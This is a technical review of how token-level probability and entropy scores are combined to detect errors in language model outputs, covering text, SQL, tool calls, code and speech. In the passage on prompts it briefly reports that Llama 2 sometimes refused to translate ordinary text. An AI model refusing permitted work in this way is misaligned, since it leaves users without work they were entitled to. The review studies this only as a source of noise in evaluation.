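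H(p) is the writer's entropy. D(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive when they don't. Suppose the writer gives "served" a probability of 0.9 and "worked" 0.1, while the substitute reverses these probabilities. The writer's entropy is 0.33, but the expected surprisal under the substitute is 2.08, even though only the choice of verb is in doubt. The substitute's entropy is also 0.33, because it doesn't depend on which word the writer chose. Taking the maximum makes the problem worse, since it selects the step where the two models disagree most.

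Entropy under a substitute model is also limited because it measures the substitute's uncertainty. If LLaMA can't predict where someone was born, the entropy is high even when GPT-3 named the right town.

The comparison between entropy and surprisal also differs between the two tables because GPT-3's interface returned only five candidate tokens per step, while LLaMA gave the full distribution. Manakul and colleagues think five candidates were probably too few, so the lower results for entropy with GPT-3 may understate how well entropy can detect hallucinations.

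Vashurin and colleagues consider results from a substitute model biased, because the substitute would not have written the text it scores. In their own benchmark, each model generates text freely and supplies its own probabilities. Every text is therefore new and needs new labels, which they got from GPT-4. These labels were 98% accurate on 97 English claims that people had also labelled, and 89% accurate on Arabic, Russian and Chinese claims.

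A substitute model can still be useful if its probabilities are corrected enough. Focus, the keyword method described earlier, also used probabilities from LLaMA 30B and reached 89.8 on the false sentences, higher than every uncorrected score from GPT-3 itself. Its adjustments for entity types and rare tokens may have removed some of the differences in style.

### Short answers

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) compare the minimum token probability with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which ranks answers in the same order as mean surprisal. The paper accompanies CVS Health's toolkit for scoring uncertainty. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. They also tested GPT-3.5, but their version didn't return token probabilities.

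| Dataset | Type of answer | Better score | F1 of the better score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSQA | Multiple choice | Minimum | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC | Multiple choice | Minimum | 0.93 |
| NQ-Open | Open-ended text | Minimum | 0.56 |
| PopQA | Open-ended text | Minimum | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | Number | Geometric mean | 0.51 |
| SVAMP | Number | Geometric mean | 0.86 |

The minimum performed best on four datasets, and the geometric mean performed best on the two with mathematics problems. The paper's table of results gives F1 only for the best score on each dataset, so it doesn't show the margins, which matter as much as the number of wins. The two scores are identical for single-token answers, so any difference between them on multiple-choice questions must come from answers with more than one token.

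These F1 scores treat correct answers as the positive class, which makes some of them look better than they are. Gemini got about 70% of the SVAMP problems right, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.82, not far below 0.86. On NQ-Open, where 28% of its answers were right, accepting every answer would give 0.44, so the minimum's 0.56 is a clearer improvement.

The pattern would make sense if the mathematics answers included working, since a longer answer has more harmless tokens that could set the minimum. But numbers may also behave differently from names, and results from one model on six datasets aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. The mathematics results of Orgad and colleagues fit the first explanation, since the minimum had a clear lead there only when they scored the exact answer alone.

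The LM-Polygraph benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues covers more tasks but doesn't include the minimum token probability. It compares the joint probability of the whole output with perplexity and mean token entropy. For short answers, the joint probability approximates the minimum reasonably well. For example, token probabilities of 0.08, 0.97 and 0.99 give a joint probability of 0.077 and a minimum of 0.08. In long texts, the joint probability falls further below the minimum because many small uncertainties accumulate in the product.

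The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Vashurin and colleagues measured quality by accuracy for MMLU and GSM8K, and for the other datasets by AlignScore, a model trained to judge factual agreement. The token counts are average lengths of the reference answers.

| Task | Tokens | Stable LM 2 12B: joint | Perplexity | Mean entropy | Mistral 7B: joint | Perplexity | Mean entropy |
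| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 3 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 4 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 30 | −0.09 | 0.02 | −0.41 | 0.06 | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| French to English | 33 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
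| German to English | 34 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 129 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

On trivia and conversational questions, the choice of aggregation hardly matters. The answers are only about four tokens long, so averaging causes little dilution and harmless improbable tokens are rare. The only large gap on short answers is for Stable LM on multiple-choice questions, where mean entropy was almost useless and joint probability worked well. Mistral shows no such gap, so the gap probably reflects how Stable LM formats its answers rather than a general weakness of entropy.

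### Longer answers

In the same table, school mathematics has the longest outputs, and the two models give opposite results on it. Both averages beat the joint probability for Stable LM, but the joint probability beats both by at least 0.11 for Mistral. A researcher who tested only one model could have confidently favoured either the averages or the joint probability, depending on the model.

None of the three scores is useful on news summaries. The results for mean entropy are strongly negative for both models, meaning that the summaries with the lowest entropy agreed least with the reference.

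Vashurin and colleagues also pooled the outputs from all tasks and both models, then grouped them by length. The last column of this table is for a sampling method that draws several answers and uses an inference model to measure their agreement.

| Output length in characters | Joint probability | Perplexity | Mean entropy | Agreement of samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
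| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Joint probability and perplexity beat sampling on outputs of up to six characters, but mean entropy beats it only on outputs of one or two characters. All three do much worse than sampling on outputs of more than 24 characters. Perplexity declines about as much as joint probability, so dividing by length doesn't prevent the decline.

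However, the groups contain different tasks. The shortest outputs are mostly multiple-choice letters, while the longer ones are summaries, translations and worked solutions. Sample agreement has a PRR of 0.77 or 0.78 in two of the longer groups, far above its 0.21 to 0.34 on individual tasks with long outputs. Much of the pooled PRR therefore probably comes from distinguishing tasks with good outputs from tasks with poor ones, which doesn't help someone who has only one task. The grey-box scores could be declining partly for the same reason.

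### Mean against maximum on eight models

Huang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared all four SelfCheckGPT baselines on eight models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Phi-3, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Later versions of the paper added the newer models. The tasks were news summarization, question answering on two datasets, and French-English translation. The researchers measured output quality as the similarity between the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of the output and the reference.

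The table shows their correlations averaged over the eight models, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means more uncertain outputs were worse.

| Task | Maximum surprisal | Mean surprisal | Maximum entropy | Mean entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Explanations (ELI5) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Search questions (Wiki-QA) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
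| Translation (WMT 2014) | −0.02 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

The mean did better overall than the maximum on every task. Mean surprisal beat maximum surprisal in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and task, lost in 6 and tied in one. Mean entropy beat maximum entropy in 22 and lost in 10. But outside news summaries, the correlations are too weak for either to make a useful detector. For Gemma 2, all four scores had the wrong sign on three of the four tasks.

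Many individual results are also imprecise. Huang and colleagues tested the four GPT models on random samples of 100 items per task because calls to these models were slow. With 100 items, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.10, which is as large as most of the gaps between mean and maximum.

The measure of quality may also favour the mean. If the reference for sentence A gives 1929 and the model writes 1931, the two sentences will have very similar embeddings, so the false sentence gets a high mark and a low minimum probability at "1931" counts as a false alarm. An output whose overall meaning is wrong gets a low mark, and its uncertainty is more likely to be spread over many tokens. The study therefore tests whether a score predicts how close an output is to the reference in general meaning, and gives little evidence about single false details.

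The prompt made a larger difference than the aggregation. With its initial system prompt to be a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, Llama 2 sometimes refused to translate, translated the prompt's example instead, or began by thanking the user for the kind instructions. Without this system prompt, the reversed correlation for mean entropy rose from 0.11 to 0.53 on news summaries and from 0.02 to 0.36 on explanations. For maximum entropy, it rose from 0.14 to 0.44 on news summaries and from about zero to 0.18 on explanations. Greetings are usually easy to predict, so they would dilute an average. Refusals differ from the reference for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge.

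Sampling methods, which compared the original output with five sampled ones or the samples with each other, gave the strongest correlation in 21 of the 32 combinations. The strongest correlation came from one of the four grey-box scores in only one combination.

### Single claims from long texts

Researchers can also divide a long text into claims, which are short enough that aggregation matters less. Vashurin and colleagues did this with generated biographies of 100 people per language. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unsupported claims.

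| Text | Joint probability | Perplexity | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| English, Jais 13B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Arabic, Jais 13B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Most differences are within the paper's stated margins of 0.01 to 0.03, except in Russian, where joint probability works to some extent and the other two are no better than chance. Joint probability is the only one of the three that falls with every extra token, so it may have done better because longer Russian claims were false more often. Claim-conditioned probability beat all three in every row, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.74.

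The benchmark reports maximum entropy for claims but mean entropy for whole outputs, so it never compares the two on the same data.

### How labels can favour one score

Santilli and colleagues use the term "mutual bias" for cases where an uncertainty score and the method of labelling answers depend on the same irrelevant property. Their main example is length. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened and the reference answer is "1931". The answer "1931" has a word-overlap F1 of 1. "The bridge opened in 1931" is just as correct, but only one of its five words is in the reference, so its F1 is 0.33 and it is labelled wrong under the common threshold of 0.5.

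A dataset might contain 100 short answers and 100 long ones, with 70 truly correct in each group. A score that rates every long answer as more uncertain than every short one would contain no information about correctness, so its true AUROC would be 0.50. If overlap labels wrongly rejected half of the correct long answers, its AUROC measured against those labels would be 0.68.

Labelling errors that depend on answer length especially distort comparisons between the minimum and the mean, because long answers tend to look less certain by the minimum and more certain by perplexity, which uses the mean log-probability. Labels that wrongly reject long answers would therefore make the minimum look better at detecting errors and the mean look worse. Labels that accept any answer containing the reference would have the opposite effect if models often give several candidate answers in one response.

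Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers, on four question-answering datasets and four models. Changing only the labels changed the methods' ranking, and joint probability, perplexity and trained probes moved the most. The researchers suggest this may explain why joint probability ranked so high in the original 2023 LM-Polygraph paper, which used ROUGE-L labels. The later benchmark relies mainly on AlignScore, which they found to be independent of length, so its good results for joint probability are harder to dismiss.

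Four people also labelled each of 450 answers. Their labels agreed best with language-model judges and AlignScore, followed by the recall version of ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference appears in the answer and so doesn't penalise extra words. Most of the other overlap and embedding measures agreed poorly with people, partly because some published thresholds gave nearly every answer the same label, and the best threshold changed with the task and with how wordy the model was. For example, the five-word answer about the bridge counts as wrong at a threshold of 0.5 but right at 0.3, which some studies use.

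Besides length, a label and a score can share a low sensitivity to single errors. "The bridge opened in 1930" has an overlap F1 of 0.80 with "The bridge opened in 1931", so an answer with the wrong year is labelled correct at any usual threshold. In a longer text, one wrong word changes the overlap less, and one improbable token changes the mean less. Overlap labels therefore mark as correct the same errors that the mean misses, and finding them doesn't improve the minimum's measured performance.

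In the LM-Polygraph results for news summaries, the choice of quality measure can substantially change how uncertainty methods compare. For Stable LM, perplexity had a PRR of 0.20 and joint probability −0.24 with ROUGE-L, a gap of 0.44. With AlignScore, they had PRRs of 0.02 and −0.09, a gap of 0.11. For Mistral, mean entropy had a PRR of 0.07 with ROUGE-L and −0.33 with AlignScore.

### Controlling for length

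The simplest control is to include answer length as a baseline. If ranking answers by their number of tokens gives an AUROC close to that of the minimum, the minimum may add very little beyond length. In the example with 200 answers, this check would reveal the problem, because length would also score 0.68.

A researcher can also compare scores only among answers of similar length. Among the 100 short answers in that example, the uninformative score is the same for every answer, so its AUROC is correctly 0.50. The length groups in the LM-Polygraph benchmark partly do this, but they need to be defined separately for each task. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* instead subtracts the score's trend with length, which uses all the data at once but depends on choosing the right shape for the trend.

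Controlling for length can also remove useful information. A sentence with five details is more likely to contain a mistake than a sentence with one, so length can be a sign of error when a single mistake makes the whole sentence false. A detector can legitimately use this signal, although a user could get the same benefit by counting tokens. Reporting results with and without the control would show how much of a score's performance comes from length.

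To get better labels, Santilli and colleagues recommend a language-model judge, checked against human labels before it is used on a new task. They warn against using the same model as the judge and in the uncertainty method, because its mistakes could then affect both. They also suspect that a judge's biases in vocabulary or style could favour methods in which a model states its confidence in words. Their tests cover only questions with a single answer, and a judge may be less reliable on summaries or long explanations.

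### One baseline among several

Many studies reduce the grey-box scores to a single table row, labelled, for example, "perplexity" or "token entropy", and this baseline can be weak. Vashurin and colleagues complain that researchers often leave out joint probability and compare new methods with entropy scores that tend to do worse. Their own benchmark includes nearly thirty methods but not minimum token probability.

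The label can also hide which aggregation the researchers used. For example, the "perplexity" of Obeso and colleagues is a maximum over each entity, so it is a different baseline from the average that Yeh and colleagues used.

The SelfCheckGPT results show how much can depend on the choice of baseline. The version that scores each sentence by its rarest word reached 85.6 on false sentences. This looks like a clear improvement over mean entropy, which scored 80.7, and the method needs no access to probabilities. However, it is slightly worse than maximum surprisal, which scored 87.5 without needing the 20 extra passages that the rarest-word method requires. Manakul and colleagues reported all four baselines, so readers can make both comparisons.

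## Results on code, database queries and speech

Suppose a user wants a list of the bridges that opened after 1931, and a model writes this database query:

`SELECT name FROM bridges WHERE opened < 1931`

The product of all the token probabilities has ranked errors better than the minimum token probability on both database queries and tool calls, even though one wrong token can ruin a whole query or program, which seems to favour the minimum. In one database query about bridges, for example, the only mistake is "<" instead of ">", but the query returns the wrong bridges. Researchers can run a program and check its result, so they depend less on the word-overlap labels that distort many studies of ordinary text.

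### Fixed syntax

Syntax determines many of the tokens in code. For example, every opening bracket needs a closing one. A good model gives such tokens a probability close to 1. The table gives scores for five tokens that syntax doesn't determine, one with probability 0.30 and four with 0.95, and for the same five plus 15 syntax tokens with probability 0.999.

| Score | Five chosen tokens | With 15 syntax tokens |
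| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Geometric mean | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Syntax hardly affects the minimum or the product, but it pushes both means towards 1, which makes the model look more confident. It changes how programs rank by either mean only if some programs contain a larger share of syntax than others.

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, compared the minimum and the arithmetic mean of token probabilities as confidence scores. Their models turned requests to a digital assistant, such as "Do I have anything going on tonight?", into short programs full of brackets. A program counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. For each score, they computed the expected calibration error, which groups programs by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy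 across the groups.

| Model | Error with the minimum | Error with the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MISO | 5.6 points | 5.5 points |
| BART-large | 6.2 points | 16.9 points |
| T5-large | 8.3 points | 18.0 points |

The mean made BART and T5 far too confident, but it worked as well as the minimum for MISO. A likely reason, given in Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme's *Did You Mean...?* (2023), is that MISO predicts a program's functions and arguments directly, without writing the brackets. MISO's architecture differs in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of syntax. These figures also don't show whether the mean or the minimum ranks errors better.

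In the follow-up study, the pair used the minimum to decide which programs to run. They took 100 programs that MISO had written with a minimum below 0.6, of which 67 were wrong. A threshold of 0.40 let through 16 of the wrong programs but blocked 17 of the 33 correct ones. They then showed people a paraphrase of each program and generated a new program from each paraphrase that people accepted. This version ran 40 correct programs and 28 wrong ones.

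### Database queries

*Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024) compared four ways of combining token probabilities for SQL database queries. An OpenAI model and CodeS, a model specialised in SQL, wrote queries for 1,034 questions from the Spider benchmark and 1,534 from the harder BIRD benchmark. A query counted as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query. Four open models supplied the token probabilities for these queries. The table shows AUROCs averaged over these four models.

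| Score | Spider | BIRD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The product was best for all four scoring models on both benchmarks. The minimum came second on Spider but last on BIRD for three of the four models, although the paper ranks it second overall.

The product may have done better partly because a query can go wrong in several places. If a model gives each of three column names a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.125, while the minimum is 0.5, the same as for a query with only one such column. The product also falls with every extra token, and harder questions often need longer queries. Ramachandran and Sarawagi did not report how well query length alone would have done.

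The test may also have understated how well the minimum works, because the scoring models were mostly rating queries that another model had written. On the SelfCheckGPT biographies, maximum surprisal lost most of its usefulness when one model scored another's text.

Ramachandran and Sarawagi also asked language models whether each query was correct and used the probability of the answer "correct" as a score. With Llama 3.1 70B, this score had an AUROC of 0.80 on both benchmarks, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for the product. With the 8B version, it had an AUROC of only 0.49 and 0.59, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for the product. The AUROC of the product from the 70B model ranged from 0.56 to 0.93 across Spider's 20 databases.

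*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends the product for short queries in which every token is critical, and a length-normalised score for longer or more complex ones. However, the product still outperformed both means on BIRD, so those results don't support the switch. The same paper proposes separating critical tokens from the rest. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, describes such a scheme, which gives less weight to formatting and table abbreviations, treats equivalent tokens as the same, and emphasises conditions and the joins between tables.

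### Tool calls

A tool call is a short piece of code that a model writes to make another program act, for example to play a song or transfer money. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where each request comes with descriptions of the functions a model may use. They compared the call's structure with the reference, so a different order of arguments didn't count as an error. They scored each model's own greedy output, which avoids the problem of substitute models. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the eight models. The sum of the surprisals ranks calls in the same order as the product of the probabilities.

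| Requests | Maximum surprisal | Mean surprisal | Sum of surprisals | Length alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One call, one function offered | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| One call, several functions offered | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Several calls, one function offered | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Several calls, several functions offered | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| All four types combined | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

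The sum was best or nearly best in every case, and length alone can't explain this. The mean did almost as well on each type of request but fell behind when the types were combined. A request that needs several calls has more chances for a mistake, and the mean loses this information because it divides by length. A real assistant handles a mixture of requests, so the combined result is probably the most relevant.

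The minimum probability ranked calls less well than the product, but it was the best calibrated. On the combined data, its calibration error was 0.075, compared with 0.147 for the product, which underestimated how likely calls were to be correct. The arithmetic and geometric means are both unsuitable as raw confidences here. Token probabilities averaged 0.97, but fewer than 90% of the calls were correct, and the geometric mean that Ye and colleagues tested had the worst calibration.

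The high token probabilities may also explain why drawing more samples didn't help. Semantic entropy over ten samples reached 0.72 on the combined data, or 0.74 when modified to ignore argument order. In one wrong call, a model added an argument, "year=1882", that the user hadn't asked for. Nearly all its tokens had a probability close to 1, so the samples repeated the mistake and differed only in details such as single or double quotation marks. The sum of surprisals could still reflect the slightly lower probability at "year".

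Ye and colleagues then used a set of rules to drop the syntax and keep only the tokens that decide which function to call, which arguments to include and what values to give them. These were a little over half of all tokens. The product's AUROC on the combined data rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but a test across models showed no systematic improvement in ranking. The product's calibration error fell from 0.147 to 0.091, and the minimum's from 0.075 to 0.053. Syntax can therefore affect even these two scores, because the model is not always nearly certain which kind of quotation mark to use.

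The benchmark also includes requests that the offered function can't fulfil. Adding the calls that models wrongly made in response to these requests raised the AUROC on single-function requests from 0.77 to 0.81 for the sum and from 0.74 to 0.78 for the maximum. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) similarly found that an entropy-based detector caught errors from irrelevant questions more readily than incorrect queries. Errors may therefore be easier to detect when a question has no valid answer.

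### Lines and functions of code

Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, compared the product with the arithmetic mean on longer outputs, but didn't test the minimum. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests, except in the repair task, where the output had to match the known fix exactly. The last two columns give the skill score after the confidences were rescaled on labelled examples. This score measures how much a confidence reduces the squared error compared with always stating the overall success rate, which would score 0.

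| Task | Correct | Raw error, product | Raw error, mean | Skill, product | Skill, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete one line (DyPyBench) | 33% | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Write a function (HumanEval) | 65% | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Write a function (MBPP) | 72% | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Repair one line (SStubs) | 20% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Before rescaling, which score was better calibrated depended mainly on how often the model was right. The product's calibration error of 0.71 on MBPP, where 72% of the functions passed, means the product was close to zero for almost every function. The mean seems to have been around 0.8 to 0.9 on all four tasks, so it looked well calibrated when most of the code was correct and badly calibrated when most of it was wrong.

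Rescaling removed most of these differences. The product had more skill than the mean for GPT-3.5 on whole functions, but the mean had more skill for Codex, an older OpenAI code model, at 0.14 against 0.11 on HumanEval and 0.12 against 0.06 on MBPP. Neither score was very useful for repairs. Spiess and colleagues also tried the geometric mean and found small but consistent improvements.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tests the maximum on newer code models. It argues that whether a program works depends on a few critical tokens, so averaging entropy over the whole program hides the signal. Five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters wrote Python for four benchmarks, and the programs were checked for correctness with hidden tests. The table shows each model's AUROC averaged over the benchmarks.

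| Model | Mean entropy | Maximum entropy | Average of the five highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Devstral Small | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The maximum beat the mean in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by a little. Averaging the five highest entropies beat the mean in all 20 and the maximum in 18. Performance rose as the number of tokens averaged increased from one to five, then levelled off. A single entropy peak can easily come from a harmless choice, such as a variable name, so five peaks are a somewhat more reliable sign of a problem.

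Some of these figures are imprecise. Qwen3-Coder-30B failed only nine of the 164 HumanEval problems, so its AUROC there depends on very few failures. The study also has no length baseline, so if harder problems need longer programs, length could explain part of the result.

For Qwen3-14B, the five highest entropies within code comments had an AUROC of 0.38, which means that programs with uncertain comments were more often correct. Ignoring the comments did not help, as the AUROC was 0.72 with code tokens only and 0.73 with all tokens.

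Running the program was a better check than any of the entropy scores. When each model wrote ten tests for its own program, the share of tests passed had an average AUROC between 0.74 and 0.76 for every model. On HumanEval with Qwen3-14B, this took 3.1 seconds per problem, compared with 2.3 seconds for the entropy score, including the time to write the program.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports weaker results for entropy. Average entropy and the entropy of the top 10% of tokens both overlapped heavily between working and failing programs. Many failing programs had low entropy, so no aggregation method could have identified them.

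### Several correct programs

If only one program is correct and the model is well calibrated over whole programs, the product of the token probabilities equals the chance that the output is right. Ramachandran and Sarawagi consider the product better founded in theory than the minimum. But the product can be too low when more than one query is correct. For example, the conditions in `x > 0 AND x < 5` can be written in either order. If a model gives each version a probability of 0.45, the product for either is 0.45, although the chance of a correct query is 0.90.

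With three such free choices, each at 0.5, the product falls to 0.125 while the minimum stays at 0.5. The query with three doubtful column names gets the same values, so neither score distinguishes style from error. The product should do better than the minimum when most of the uncertain tokens are real decisions, and worse when many of them are matters of style. Tool calls allow little variation in style. In the study by Ye and colleagues, ten sampled calls fell into 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 for answers to ordinary questions. Long functions have far more free choices, which may be why the product's advantage is less consistent for them.

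The results also depend on how "correct" is defined. In a study by Spiess and colleagues, about half of the GPT-3.5 line completions that passed the tests differed from the original line. Exact matching would count all of these as errors, which could make a score that penalises every stylistic choice look better than it is. Exact matching can also make a model look overconfident. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found that T5-base was much less overconfident about its SQL when they compared the results of running the queries instead of the query text.

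### Words in speech recognition

Speech recognisers output words as tokens, but a person correcting a transcript wants to know which words are doubtful, so researchers combine the token scores within each word. The choice of aggregation should make little difference, because most words have few tokens and there is usually only one correct spelling.

Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition*, trained their recogniser on audiobooks and tested it on four sets of recordings. These are the AUROCs for finding wrong words, using log-probabilities:

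| Recordings | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audiobooks, clean | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.809 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.805 |
| TED talks | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.803 |
| Volunteers reading short texts | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.609 |

Across all data sets and measures, the product and the minimum were both significantly better than the mean, and did not differ significantly from each other. Words with more tokens were wrong more often, and the mean discards that information by adjusting for length.

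Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, found that the best aggregation depends on the token score. The product worked best with the highest probability at each step and with ordinary entropy. They also tried Tsallis entropy, which reacts more strongly to slight doubt:

H = (1 − Σ p(v)^α) / (α − 1), with α = 1/3

For a step with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, ordinary entropy is 0.06 and this version is 0.32. They suggest that the product is needed to compensate for a less sensitive score, while the minimum is enough for a more sensitive one.

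Laptev and Ginsburg tested two types of speech recogniser on audiobooks. With Tsallis entropy on the harder recordings, the mean had a slightly higher AUROC for one type (0.90 against 0.88 for the minimum), while the minimum was clearly better for the other (0.86 against 0.80). Word length in tokens doesn't explain this, because the second recogniser used fewer tokens per word (1.8 compared with 3), which should have made the two aggregations more alike. They recommend the minimum for both types because it was more dependable.

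Later speech systems still differ in how they aggregate. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a system for transcribing lectures and interviews with OpenAI's Whisper model, reports that the minimum and the product performed about equally well and better than the mean. It also notes that Whisper can write the same spoken word with different capitals or token splits, which divides the word's probability among the versions. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) chooses the mean because it adjusts for word length, the property that Oneață and colleagues found harmful. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (2025) avoids aggregation by training Whisper to produce a confidence for each token and using the last token's confidence for the whole word.
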